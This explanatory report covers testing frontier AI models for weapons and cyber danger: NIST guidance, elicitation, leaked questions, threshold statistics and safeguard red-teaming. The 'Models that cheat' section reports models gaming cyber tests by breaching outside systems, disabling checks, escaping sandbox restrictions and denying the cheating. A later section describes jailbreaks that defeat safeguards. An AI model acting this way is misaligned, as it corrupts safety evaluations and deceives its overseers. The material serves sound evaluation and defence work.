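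The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that deciding to automate a test can distort it, because evaluators drift towards whatever a machine can mark. It wants them to check automated marking against human marking on a sample of answers. A coalition of civil rights and civil society groups pointed out in its response to AI 800-2, *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), that evaluation standards define what evaluators measure as well as how. An ability with no convenient benchmark, such as deceiving a help desk over the phone, can therefore drop out of a programme of danger tests without anyone deciding to drop it.

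The protocol for running the test sets out which questions to include, how to word the prompts, which tools the model gets, how many attempts it has and how the team marks the answers. Marking has to be the same for every model, but prompts can differ. A company choosing between two products for its staff would reasonably give both the same prompt, whereas one that wants to know the worst a model could do should give each model the prompt that suits it best. The network advises evaluators who refine a protocol during testing to record every change, the reason for it and its effect on the score. The team also has to debug the test before it trusts a low score.

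The final part of AI 800-2 covers analysis and reporting. Evaluators estimate the uncertainty in the score, publish enough detail for others to check it, and limit their claims to what the test supports. For example, a test might support the claim that "the model solved three of forty tasks, with these tools and up to twenty attempts each," but not that "the model cannot hack."

The most substantial criticism of the draft comes from Princeton University researchers, whose *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that NIST treats the number of attempts per question mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, when repeated attempts should be a basic requirement. The researchers had tested 14 frontier models in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five runs per task. The same AI agent often succeeded on one run and failed on the next under identical conditions, and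 rewording an instruction without changing its meaning could make it fail. Accuracy rose steadily across models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but reliability barely improved.

The Princeton group was thinking mostly of customers, for whom an agent that works 70% of the time is a liability. The same agent is a good tool for an attacker who can try again. A company testing for danger should therefore take the advice on repeated runs and rewording but be careful about which summary figure it reports. An average over five runs describes the customer's experience, while the best of many runs is often closer to the attacker's. NIST notes in the draft that high-stakes assessments may focus on best-case or worst-case behaviour. The researchers also want evaluators to treat the release of transcripts, the full records of what an agent did, as a condition of any serious safety evaluation.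 Publishing transcripts from tests of weapons knowledge would be unwise, but a company can still give them to its own validators.

### Elicitation and reduced-safeguard models

Testing only the version customers will get understates what a determined attacker could extract, partly because refusals distort the scores. If refusals are marked wrong, a model that knows every answer but refuses half the questions scores 50%, the same as a model that answers every question and gets half wrong. Government testers avoid this problem by using models with reduced safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has run cyber evaluations without the developers' filters and with internet access, to match what a capable human attacker could do.

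Some safeguards are separate programs that scan requests and answers, and a developer can disconnect them. Others are refusals the model learned in training, and removing them takes further training, which can damage the model's abilities. A team can check for damage by running the reduced-safeguard model and the ordinary one on harmless tasks about as difficult as the dangerous ones. If the reduced-safeguard model does noticeably worse, its scores on the dangerous tasks are also too low.

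Elicitation aims to close the rest of the gap between a model's first attempt and its best one. Much of this work goes into the scaffold, the software that lets the model run commands, keep notes and correct its mistakes. NIST recommends giving the model the tools that a human expert would use, such as a debugger for cyber tasks, and reading transcripts to find tools that it tried to use but didn't have. In pilot studies by the US and UK institutes, models did better on DNA and protein sequence tasks once they could run Python code and standard biology software.

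Tuning a scaffold on the test questions will inflate the model's score. NIST's solution is to tune it on a "development set" of similar tasks, then run the real test with the scaffold fixed.

An internal team's results are comparable with a government team's only if the two teams match in model version, tools, number of attempts, computing budget and skill. The internal team can match the first three. The budget is harder to match because neither CAISI nor the NSA has published what it spends on a test. The best substitute is the budget of the attacker in the threat profile, whom federal testers are presumably also trying to imitate. A team can spend what that attacker would and plot the score against spending. If the score is still rising when the budget is used up, the test has not reached the model's limit. NIST advises evaluators to allow for any remaining gap when they interpret the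 result, and to forecast how much outsiders will improve the model's performance after release.

Realistic tools also create risks. After agents in one cyber test acted against real people, AISI tightened its control of internet access and began monitoring evaluations in real time, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

### Leaked test questions

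Benchmark questions end up in training data, as do published solutions to hacking puzzles and descriptions of known software flaws. An agent with internet access can also look up the answer during the test. Both raise the score without improving the ability being tested.

Memorising test questions makes a model seem more dangerous than it is, but it can also make a newer model seem safer by comparison. Companies often argue that a new model is safe because it scores no higher than an older one already in use. If the older model memorised the questions and the new one didn't, the new model can be more capable and still score lower.

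AITE, NIST's programme of held-out tests, avoids such leaks. Participation is voluntary, and NIST will accept any model that meets its technical requirements, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. NIST plans to expand the programme in four phases, and the first takes only a limited number of outside models and tasks. NIST has cautioned against reading too much into the early results because the first version has few datasets. For now, a company can use AITE as an outside check on its general benchmarks. If a model does very well on public tests of reasoning but poorly on hidden ones, it was probably trained on the public ones, and the company should then also distrust its scores on public tests of dangerous abilities.

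Scale AI, which builds tests for AI models, developed the chemistry benchmark DualChem under a research agreement with the centre that is now CAISSI. Experts compiled its 600 questions on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis procedures, and PhD-level evaluators reviewed them. All of the questions could be useful to either a legitimate chemist or a malicious one. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reported that Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which typically got about 50% of the questions right, and that the best got about 67%. Scale's policy chief, Max Fenkell, said it was essential that models had never seen the questions, because models "overfit" to widely distributed tests.

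Those scores are probably more trustworthy than scores on a public chemistry test, but they don't show how much leakage had inflated the public ones. To measure that, Scale would have to run the same models on comparable public and held-out questions. FedScoop also gave no score for human chemists, so 67% is hard to interpret. The more revealing finding was that the models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could have a harmful use, and their willingness to answer didn't depend on how the risk compared with the benefit. This is a warning for developers that rely on their models to refuse borderline chemistry questions.

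An internal team can copy the design of federal held-out tests without having the questions. People who have no part in training write a private set of tasks, and the developer saves some of the tasks for later models. The team searches the training data for the questions and their answers. It can also compare the model's scores on old public questions and new private ones of the same difficulty. A much higher score on the public questions is a sign that they leaked into the training data. Outsiders who supply a test need an agreement with the developer about logs, because running the test on a model that the developer hosts sends every question to the developer's computers.

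### Models that cheat

An agent can also earn a high score by cheating. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported how often this happens in AISI's cyber tests, where a model has to find a hidden string of characters by breaking into a simulated system. AISI counted an action as cheating if it went outside the systems allowed by the rules, or broke another explicit rule, in order to take a shortcut, whether or not the model intended to deceive. Nobody prompted the models to cheat. A second AI model flagged violations in the record of each run, and AISI tested this monitor against examples that people had identified by hand.

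All five models AISI tested tried to cheat. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, gives the rates over 475 runs per model as 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 9.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. These rates are lower bounds, since the monitor may have missed some cases. Cheating rates didn't consistently rise or fall with capability, and AISI attributes much of the variation to how each developer trains its models. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reported that the OpenAI models mostly attacked systems outside the task or searched the internet for solutions, while the Anthropic models tended to bypass the test environment's restrictions.

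These figures count attempts. AISI reads transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results, and to the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated those results. However, cheating significantly affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an independent evaluation group.

Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* describes how CAISI, the American centre, searched its old test logs with an AI tool and found successful cheating. On one internal benchmark, models were supposed to exploit a particular flaw in a server, but in at least 4.8% of the logs they scored a success by crashing the server with a flood of traffic instead. On two public benchmarks the share was 0.3% or less. Agents looked up the answers online on one of these, and on the other they fetched newer versions of the code they were supposed to repair or switched off the checks that would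 have failed them. Even a few per cent matters in a danger test, because the whole result may consist of two or three successes, and one false success could take the model over a threshold.

Asking a model whether it cheated doesn't help much. In AISI's experiments, the models didn't reliably admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was no more reliable, because it often didn't mention the cheating. In some runs, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway. A developer can at least read all of its own model's reasoning, which AISI couldn't do for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

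Reading transcripts works for now. A small team can begin with the runs that the scoring program marked as successes, since only those can inflate the score, and use an AI monitor to check the rest. Hamin and Edelman also recommend closing loopholes in the tasks and stating the rules clearly in the prompt. If the model has internet access, the rules should let it search for techniques, as a real attacker would, but not for the solution to the specific task.

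Before the test, a human expert should solve each task to confirm that it is solvable. In the most alarming run in AISI's study, the task was impossible because AISI had misconfigured it. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, and set off a security alert. When the team finds a run in which the model cheated, it should fix the loophole and run the task again. Deleting the run could hide a real ability, since the model may also be able to solve the task without cheating.

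### Scores and what people can do with a model

A test with fresh questions and no cheating can still mislead, because a model that answers well may not help a person succeed in the laboratory. The best evidence on this gap comes from a randomised laboratory trial. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers that block dangerous requests switched off.

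Participants worked alone over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, on five tasks that together modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the stand-in. They got safety training and a four-hour course on using AI models but no scientific instructions, and had to pick their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Assessors didn't know which group had produced each sample.

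Only four participants with AI models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, and the difference was not significant. The models had beaten experts on written biology benchmarks, so a company relying on those scores alone would have expected much better results. Participants had trouble getting accurate help from the models, especially with assembling DNA, where the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Heavier use of the models didn't predict success on growing cells, the only task that enough people completed to analyse.

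The trial doesn't show that the models were useless to novices, because with only nine successes in total it had little power, as Hong and colleagues acknowledge. They had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they actually saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Other results tended to favour the AI group. In growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62.

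The trial also tested only one type of attacker under one set of conditions. Its participants were novices, and a trained biologist would have spotted more of the models' mistakes. They didn't have to find a laboratory or buy materials, which raised their chances of success compared with a real attacker's, but they also had no purpose-built software around the models, which lowered them. Models have improved a great deal since the summer of 2025. Hong and colleagues say their figures may not be suitable as an estimate of the worst case, so a developer releasing a model now can't cite them as evidence that it is safe to release.

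Few companies can run an eight-week laboratory study for every release. NIST suggests that a company, or several together, run such a study occasionally, find the steps where people get stuck, and write inexpensive benchmark questions about those steps. If a new model scores well below the studied model on those questions, it probably gives no more help than the studied model did. If it scores higher, the company needs a new study because the old one doesn't cover the new model.

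Evaluators should pilot the study first, because Hong and colleagues misjudged the difficulty of their tasks and so lost most of their statistical power. NIST recommends a sample large enough to rule out a worrying effect. It also recommends looking closely at the most successful participants, because an attacker needs only one capable person. Counting the intermediate steps participants complete, as Hong and colleagues did, gives the study something to measure when hardly anyone finishes.

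## Comparing test scores with a danger threshold

A company that trusts its test results still has to decide whether they put the model over a danger threshold. The big American developers define their thresholds by what a model could help somebody do, rather than by a test score. Deciding whether a model that solved 62% of the hacking tasks could automate attacks on well-defended targets is therefore mostly a matter of expert judgement. Once the company has turned the description into a threshold score, statistics can show whether the test was large enough to tell if the model is above or below it.

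### Published thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, for each danger it tracks. The framework is meant to prevent the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If a model reaches High, OpenAI must have safeguards in place before release. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, and must halt further development until it has specified adequate ones.

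Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, has "critical capability levels" for severe harm. For weapons, it also has a lower "tracked" level for harm that is significant but not severe. Anthropic calls its two weapons thresholds CB-1 and CB-2.

| Company | Chemical and biological weapons | Cyberattack |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CB-1: significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use known weapons. CB-2: replaces one of the few hundred leading specialists a well-funded team would need for a new weapon | No threshold |
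| OpenAI | High: gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. Critical: lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without people | High: automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without people, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
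| Google DeepMind | Tracked: helps attackers with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of significant harm. Critical: helps the same attackers enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Critical: helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |

How much a model helps can only be judged against a baseline. To assess help for novices making weapons, OpenAI compares the model with the tools available in 2021. Google's baseline is a world without generative AI, and Anthropic's CB-2 gives a world with only the best models of 2023 as an example. Under NIST's marginal risk, each new model looks harmless compared with the last one. Fixed baselines avoid this problem, but Google reintroduces some of it later because it may consider what other companies' public models can already do when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

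The OpenAI levels may change, since Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was revising the framework. The April 2025 version was still in force in late October, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026).

### How companies decide that a model has crossed

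Google has the most explicit procedure of the three. It runs "early warning evaluations" and sets an alert threshold below each critical level. The gap between them, the safety buffer, is meant to be wide enough that a model triggers the alert before it could reach the critical level between two full assessments. An alert leads to a closer assessment, with outside experts if needed. If the assessors conclude that the model is still far from the critical level, Google may change the alert threshold. That is reasonable if the threshold was too sensitive, but a company could also do it to dismiss an unwelcome finding, so a validator should closely examine any alert threshold that was changed after a model reached it.

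OpenAI has published the fullest account of a model crossing a danger threshold. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model still in development. It tightened security and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the stricter rules. It confirmed the finding 25 days later in *Path to Astra* (2026).

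By then, OpenAI had a perfect score on a public test of writing attacks for known software flaws. A perfect score doesn't show how far a model's ability exceeds what the test requires, and OpenAI also worried that the answers had leaked into the training data. It built a new test from 20 serious flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, that had only recently become public. Astra did far better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then had Astra attack a well-defended browser and operating system. It broke out of the browser to run commands on the host computer, and in the operating system it went from an ordinary user account to full control.

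These demonstrations needed hardly any statistics, because a few real successes are strong evidence that a model has crossed a threshold defined by what it can do. Some judgement was still needed, since the threshold refers to "many" critical systems and OpenAI described two kinds. Showing that a model is *under* a threshold is much harder, because the company has to rely on the model's failures as evidence, and a model can fail for reasons that would not stop an attacker.

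Anthropic's recent findings on CB-2 are of this harder kind. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, the report released with the model, Anthropic placed it over CB-1 but under CB-2 and called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Anthropic also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, which is close to a description of CB-2. It reached the same finding for Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty".

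*Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, concluded that the finding for Mythos 5.1 depended mostly on sessions in which people questioned the model and found its strategic judgement, ideas and technical advice inadequate. The newest automated CB-2 test the reviewers knew of dated from May 2026. Human assessment may well be the right method, since nobody has a benchmark for whether a model can replace a world-class weapons specialist, but it gives a validator no score to recalculate. The validator can instead ask how many specialists took part and how far they disagreed. It would also help to include some advice written by an expert, without telling the assessors which it was, and see whether they rated it higher than the model's.

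Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 5 by comparing it with Mythos 5. It found that Opus 5 posed no greater chemical and biological risk, and therefore kept the protections it already used. This saves a lot of testing, but it relies on the earlier assessment of Mythos 5 being correct. If Mythos 5 was actually over the CB-2 threshold, a model that is no more dangerous could be over it too.

Showing that a model is below a danger threshold has also become harder outside biology. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that ruling out its automated research threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like", and it began publishing sabotage risk reports whether or not a model had crossed that threshold. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* notes that Anthropic similarly adds protections even for models it places below its CB-2 weapons threshold. The paper proposes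 keeping the thresholds as red lines but adding warning levels between them, based on how far a model has reduced each obstacle an attacker faces. This would suit the available tests better, since a test can measure help with one step much more directly than help with an entire weapon.

### Accuracy on the test and accuracy beyond it

Suppose a company considers a model over its cyber threshold if it can solve 66% of a certain class of hacking tasks. The threshold covers the whole class, but the test contains only some of those tasks. NIST AI 800-3, by Keller and colleagues, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well the model does on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on all the questions that might have been in the test. Attackers won't limit themselves to the tasks in the test, so a danger threshold nearly always concerns generalized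 accuracy.

The best estimate of both may be the same 62%, but the uncertainty differs. When the questions are fixed, the only uncertainty is that the model may pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. When the questions represent a wider class, uncertainty also comes from which questions the team happened to pick.

Evaluators often report one interval without saying which quantity it describes. A common formula bases the interval on the standard deviation of the results divided by the square root of the number of questions. According to NIST's *New Report*, the agency's summary of AI 800-3, this interval is valid for generalized accuracy but wider than necessary. It is too wide for benchmark accuracy because it accounts for variation in the choice of questions, which is fixed. NIST found that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.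 Evaluators can then conclude that one model is better at those questions, but not that it is better at the kind of work they represent.

### A worked example with 200 tasks

In an invented example, a model makes five attempts at each of 200 hacking tasks and succeeds in 620 of the 1,000 attempts, or 62%. The company's danger threshold is 66%.

If the evaluator treats all 1,000 attempts as independent, the standard error is the square root of 0.62 × 0.38 / 1,000, or about 1.5 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of 62%, from about 59% to 65%. The 66% threshold is above this interval, so the company might report that the model is below the threshold.

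But five attempts at one task aren't five separate pieces of evidence, because a model that misses a flaw on its first attempt will probably miss it on the second. Suppose the correlation between attempts at the same task is 0.6, where 0 means the attempts are independent and 1 means all five always end the same way. The variance (the square of the standard error) grows by a factor of 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.6 = 3.4. The 1,000 attempts then give only as much information as about 294 independent ones, and the interval widens to about 56.5% to 67.5%. That interval includes the line at 66%, so the company can't rule out that the model has crossed it.

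The table shows how the interval changes with the quantity and the test size, assuming the same 62% score and, where it matters, the same correlation.

| Test and calculation | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 200 tasks, 5 attempts, treated as independent | 59.0% to 65.0% |
| 200 tasks, 5 attempts, generalized accuracy | 56.5% to 67.5% |
| 200 tasks, 5 attempts, benchmark accuracy | 60.1% to 63.9% |
| 200 tasks, 1 attempt, generalized accuracy | 55.3% to 68.7% |
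| 200 tasks, 20 attempts, generalized accuracy | 56.7% to 67.3% |
| 400 tasks, 5 attempts, generalized accuracy | 58.1% to 65.9% |

Treating the attempts as independent gives the wrong interval for both quantities, too narrow for generalized accuracy and too wide for benchmark accuracy. Going from five to twenty attempts per task quadruples the cost of the test but moves the upper end of the interval by only about a fifth of a point. Doubling the number of tasks instead costs half as much as running twenty attempts, and it brings the upper end just below the danger threshold. Repeated attempts are still worth running, since an attacker can retry, but a team that needs a narrower interval should spend its money on new tasks.

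The company also has to decide in advance which end of the interval counts. Under a cautious rule, a model is under the line only when the whole interval is below 66%. The model tested on 200 tasks fails this rule, so the company must add safeguards or test further. Under a lenient rule, a model is over the line only when the whole interval is above 66%, and the same model passes easily. OpenAI's "cannot rule out" in August expressed the cautious rule. The cautious rule also gives a company a reason to run bigger tests, because a small test produces a wide interval, which is more likely to reach 66%. Under the lenient rule, a company could avoid being found over a threshold by testing very little.

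The interval around a test score doesn't account for mistakes in the test itself. Weak tools or leaked questions shift the whole interval, and adding more tasks of the same kind won't reveal the shift.

### The generalized linear mixed model

The worked example took the correlation of 0.6 as given. In practice the evaluator has to estimate it, and Keller and colleagues recommend considering a generalized linear mixed model, which other fields have used for a long time and AI evaluators seldom use. A simple version for pass-or-fail tasks is:

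ln( p_ij / (1 − p_ij) ) = α + β_i + u_j, where u_j ~ N(0, σ²)

Here p_ij is the probability that model i succeeds in one attempt at task j. The left side is the logarithm of the odds, also called the logit. It can take any value, so the terms on the right can be added up without ever producing a probability below 0 or above 1. The terms on the right are:

- α, the intercept, is the log-odds that a chosen reference model succeeds at a task of average difficulty.
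- β_i is how much better or worse model i does than the reference model. For the reference model itself it is zero.
- u_j is how easy task j is. A positive value means an easier task and a negative value a harder one.
- σ² is the variance of the u_j, or how much the tasks differ in difficulty. The model assumes that their difficulties follow a normal distribution (the bell curve).

The β_i are "fixed effects", because the evaluator cares about those particular models. The u_j are "random effects", because the evaluator treats the tasks as a sample from a larger class. A statistical model with both kinds of effects is called "mixed".

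If α + β_i is 0.9, the model solves a task of average difficulty 71% of the time. On a hard task with u_j = −2, the log-odds fall to −1.1 and the success rate to 25%. On an easy task with u_j = 2, the success rate rises to 95%. Generalized accuracy is the average of these rates over the full range of task difficulty, and it usually differs from the rate on a task of average difficulty. In the invented test, a correlation of 0.6 corresponds to a σ of about 3.5. A model with 62% generalized accuracy would then solve a task of average difficulty about 77% of the time, so an evaluator who reported 77% would overstate its generalized accuracy.

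Other researchers have adapted the formula to their own tests. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) had several AI models answer the same yes-or-no questions about 200 scientific papers. It gave each paper its own random effect, since a confusing paper makes every question about it harder. A company could do the same with hacking tasks, giving a random effect to each piece of software that several tasks share. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) used a random effect for each prompt because it ran the same prompts many times under different conditions.

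Keller and colleagues fitted mixed models to the results of 22 frontier models on three general benchmarks. Their estimates of generalized accuracy were close to those from the simpler methods, but had narrower intervals. The narrower intervals depend on the mixed models' extra assumptions. If a hacking test consists mostly of tasks the model always solves or never solves, a bell curve describes it badly, and the evaluator should check the fit before relying on the narrower interval.

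For a danger test, the more valuable result may be the split between variation across questions and variation across repeated attempts at the same question. NIST gives the example of two sets of tasks, word problems about tables and judgements of whether arguments are valid, on which a group of models averaged about 83%. The models did fairly consistently well on some table problems and badly on others, but were less consistent on any given argument. Two hacking models that both score 62% can differ in the same way. If one always solves the same 62% of tasks, retrying gains the attacker nothing. If the other has a 62% chance at every task, at least one of five attempts will succeed 99% of the time. A company that compares only the averages with its danger threshold would treat these two models as equally dangerous.

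A team can also use the estimates of u_j to check its tasks. On a set of difficult science questions, NIST found that the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for AI models. A team that relies on its experts' sense of which tasks are hard could therefore misjudge how close a model is to a threshold.

A small enough test will find no evidence of a difference between any two models. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* found no evidence that four of its models differed from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which is a fair result for a comparison of research assistants. But a company that wants to call a new model no more dangerous than an old one should report the largest value of β_i, relative to the old model, that its data can't exclude.

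### Judging a model against a secret threshold

A company cannot directly compare its model's scores with the threshold for covered frontier models under Executive Order 14409, because the tasks and the threshold are both secret. It can therefore mistakenly release a covered model without offering it for review, or hold back a model that was never covered. The first mistake breaks no law, because the scheme is voluntary, but it defeats the purpose of following the scheme.

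A company could set its own threshold on its internal cyber test, with a safety margin below it, as a proxy for the federal one. Training compute, the amount of calculation used to build a model, is the easiest proxy to measure, and earlier American rules and bills set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. De Mooy points out that more efficient methods weaken such a limit over time, and that further training can change what a model can do while using little compute. A cyber test score is a better proxy, although nobody outside the government knows what score corresponds to the federal threshold.

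A company can still reason about how much margin to leave. Suppose it thinks the federal threshold is equally likely to fall anywhere from 50% to 70% on its own test. A model that scores 62% then has a 60% chance of being covered. If the company considers a missed case nine times as bad as a needless delay, it should submit any model with more than a 10% chance of being covered, which means any model that scores over 52%. If it considers the two mistakes equally bad, the cutoff should be 60%. The 50% to 70% range is a guess, but writing it down lets a validator challenge it. Anthropic's experience suggests caution about margins. Its early policy required tests with a sixfold buffer in effective compute, and the company dropped the figure because the science couldn't support such precise predictions.

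Some public evidence can narrow the range. De Mooy lists a two-week restricted release of GPT-5.6 among the government's interventions this summer, and OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol High but not Critical. If the government was treating that model as covered, the federal threshold was below OpenAI's Critical. The agencies had not yet finished their framework, so the threshold may have changed since. A competitor could also run its own tests on GPT-5.6. The public version refuses some cyber requests, so it would probably score too low, and the competitor would then set its own threshold too low. That error would cause delays but no missed cases.

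The company can also ask the government for a determination, which is the only way to get a definitive answer. A company that asks is unlikely to miss a covered model, provided that the model doesn't improve much afterwards. The delay is hard to predict, because the order's 30-day limit applies to the government's access to a covered model, not to the time it takes to decide whether a model is covered. The agencies don't have to share their assessments, so the company may learn yes or no without a reason. That still helps the company locate the threshold on its own test. If the answer is no for a model that scored 55% and yes for one that scored 64%, the threshold lies between those scores, at least until the NSA changes it.

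The third option is to treat every new top model as covered. The company doesn't have to guess the threshold and will catch most covered models, but it accepts a wait of up to a month for models that may not need one. It can also miss some covered models, because cheaper models can be dangerous too. This option would have missed GPT-6.1 Terra, which OpenAI rated Critical even though it costs half as much to use as GPT-6.1 Sol.

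A sensible company would probably combine the three, using the proxy to clear models that are plainly weak, asking about any model near the threshold, and treating those models as covered while it waits for an answer. OpenAI did something like this with its own threshold in August, when it imposed stricter controls on Astra before it had a final finding. Such caution takes resources even when it causes no delay. Constantin estimated that the new monitoring uses about 20% of compute.

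### The NSA's double role

The company's uncertainty would matter less if someone outside the NSA could check that the secret threshold was sound. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. No outside body with technical expertise could catch a mistake. The director must consult other officials, but that is a much weaker check than having someone rerun the analysis. Outsiders would not know if the NSA were counting repeated attempts as independent evidence, as in the worked example.

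As a remedy, the federation proposes using federally funded research and development centres, which are independent organisations that do long-term work for the government. Its candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and centres run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. They already have secure facilities and experience in AI and cybersecurity. Because their contracts restrict outside work, they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when they approve cloud services for government use.

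The federation admits that another assessor adds time and expense, but considers both manageable. The more serious weakness is that these centres work under contract to the Department of War, which is also the NSA's parent department. They would therefore be much less independent of the agency they were checking than of the developers. They could probably still catch a technical error, which is the federation's main concern, but they seem less likely to tell their biggest customer that it had set the threshold in the wrong place for political reasons.

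Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* objects to the choice of agency, arguing that an opaque process run by an intelligence agency damages public trust in the United States and abroad.

There is a good case for keeping the test tasks secret. NIST hides the questions in its AITE programme because they could leak into training data. The NSA also has reasons of its own, since a realistic test of advanced hacking would contain working attacks and the choice of tasks might reveal which techniques the agency values.

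The case for hiding the threshold as well is weaker, because a developer can't easily tune a model to finish just below a given score on a test it has never seen. A description in words would also give away much less than the exact score, both to developers and to foreign governments, which might learn something from what Washington considers dangerous. OpenAI and Google have published such descriptions of their own cyber thresholds. De Mooy asks the government for roughly that much: an unclassified account of the kinds of ability that make a model covered, the standard of evidence, and how the director reaches a decision. A company could then set its proxy line from the description and would need to ask the NSA only about the models that came close.

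## Testing whether safeguards hold

A company can often still release a model that is over a danger threshold if the model's safeguards work. OpenAI rated GPT-6.1 Terra Critical for cyberattack, and customers can use it, so the case for its release depends on the safeguards. Capability tests provide almost no evidence about safeguards, because testers run many of them on models with reduced safeguards, and most of the tasks are harmless stand-ins that an ordinary model would attempt anyway. A filter that blocks real attacks won't react to a competition puzzle, so the puzzle can't show whether the filter works.

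An appendix to AI 800-1 lists the usual protections. A developer can keep dangerous material out of the training data, train the model to refuse harmful requests, and add filters that scan requests and answers. It can also ban accounts that misuse the model, reserve the riskiest features for vetted customers, or release the model in stages. Some of these protections stop working if the developer publishes the weights. For example, no one can ban a user who runs the model on their own computer.

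In the same document, NIST warns that safeguards are often "underdeveloped and brittle". A model that has learned to refuse a harmful request will often comply if somebody rewords it or adds text. NIST also found few techniques for judging whether a safeguard is adequate in real conditions. The best safeguards have improved since NIST wrote this in January 2025, but the warning still applies to many models. Under Objective 5, NIST therefore asks developers for evidence that a safeguard works before they rely on it.

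### Running a safeguard test

The company first writes down what the safeguards must prevent and whom they must stop. A claim like "The model is protected against misuse" is too vague to test. For the ransomware gang described earlier, the claim might be that three people with ordinary paid accounts, working for four weeks, can't get the model to produce working attacks on newly discovered flaws. The company would need a separate claim for a foreign intelligence service, because safeguards that stop a gang may not stop a state.

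Next, the company assigns a red team and fixes its budget. NIST recommends choosing people who could plausibly succeed and have no reason to want to fail, then giving them a clear goal, a measure of success and an incentive to reach the goal. The company compares the team's skill, money and time with the attacker's and makes up for any shortfall, for example by giving the team more access or splitting the task into pieces. The team should know at least as much about the system as an attacker could find out. Unless the company sets the budget in advance, a failed attack doesn't show how much effort the team made.

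The team then records the hours and attempts each successful attack took, the accounts banned along the way, and any inside information the attack used. It also records whether the attack worked on one request or many. A jailbreak is any technique that gets past a model's safeguards. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a field, so an attacker needs to find it only once.

The test record should include banned accounts because monitoring is a safeguard too. Suppose each attempt has a 1.4% chance of succeeding and a 5% chance of getting the account banned. An attacker with one account then has about a 22% chance of succeeding before losing it (1.4 divided by 6.4). With three accounts, the chance of at least one success is about 52%. The risk therefore depends heavily on how easily attackers can open new accounts, which a red team that the company has exempted from bans will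 never measure.

The company next repairs the safeguard, either by blocking the one attack or by fixing the weakness behind it. Blocking the attack is quicker, but a small variation may get through. The company then retests with both old and new attacks, because a repair can fail or open another gap. Some developers skip this step. When FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro for *Security Stress Test* (2026), a publicly available jailbreak for the previous model worked on the new one without changes. Low-skill attackers succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every field tested.

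Finally, the company states the remaining risk in terms of the original claim. It might write, "One team needed 90 hours and eleven accounts to find a universal jailbreak. We fixed the weakness, and a second team found none in 200 hours." That is more useful to whoever decides on the release than "safeguards tested and effective". The company then adds the margin of safety that NIST recommends.

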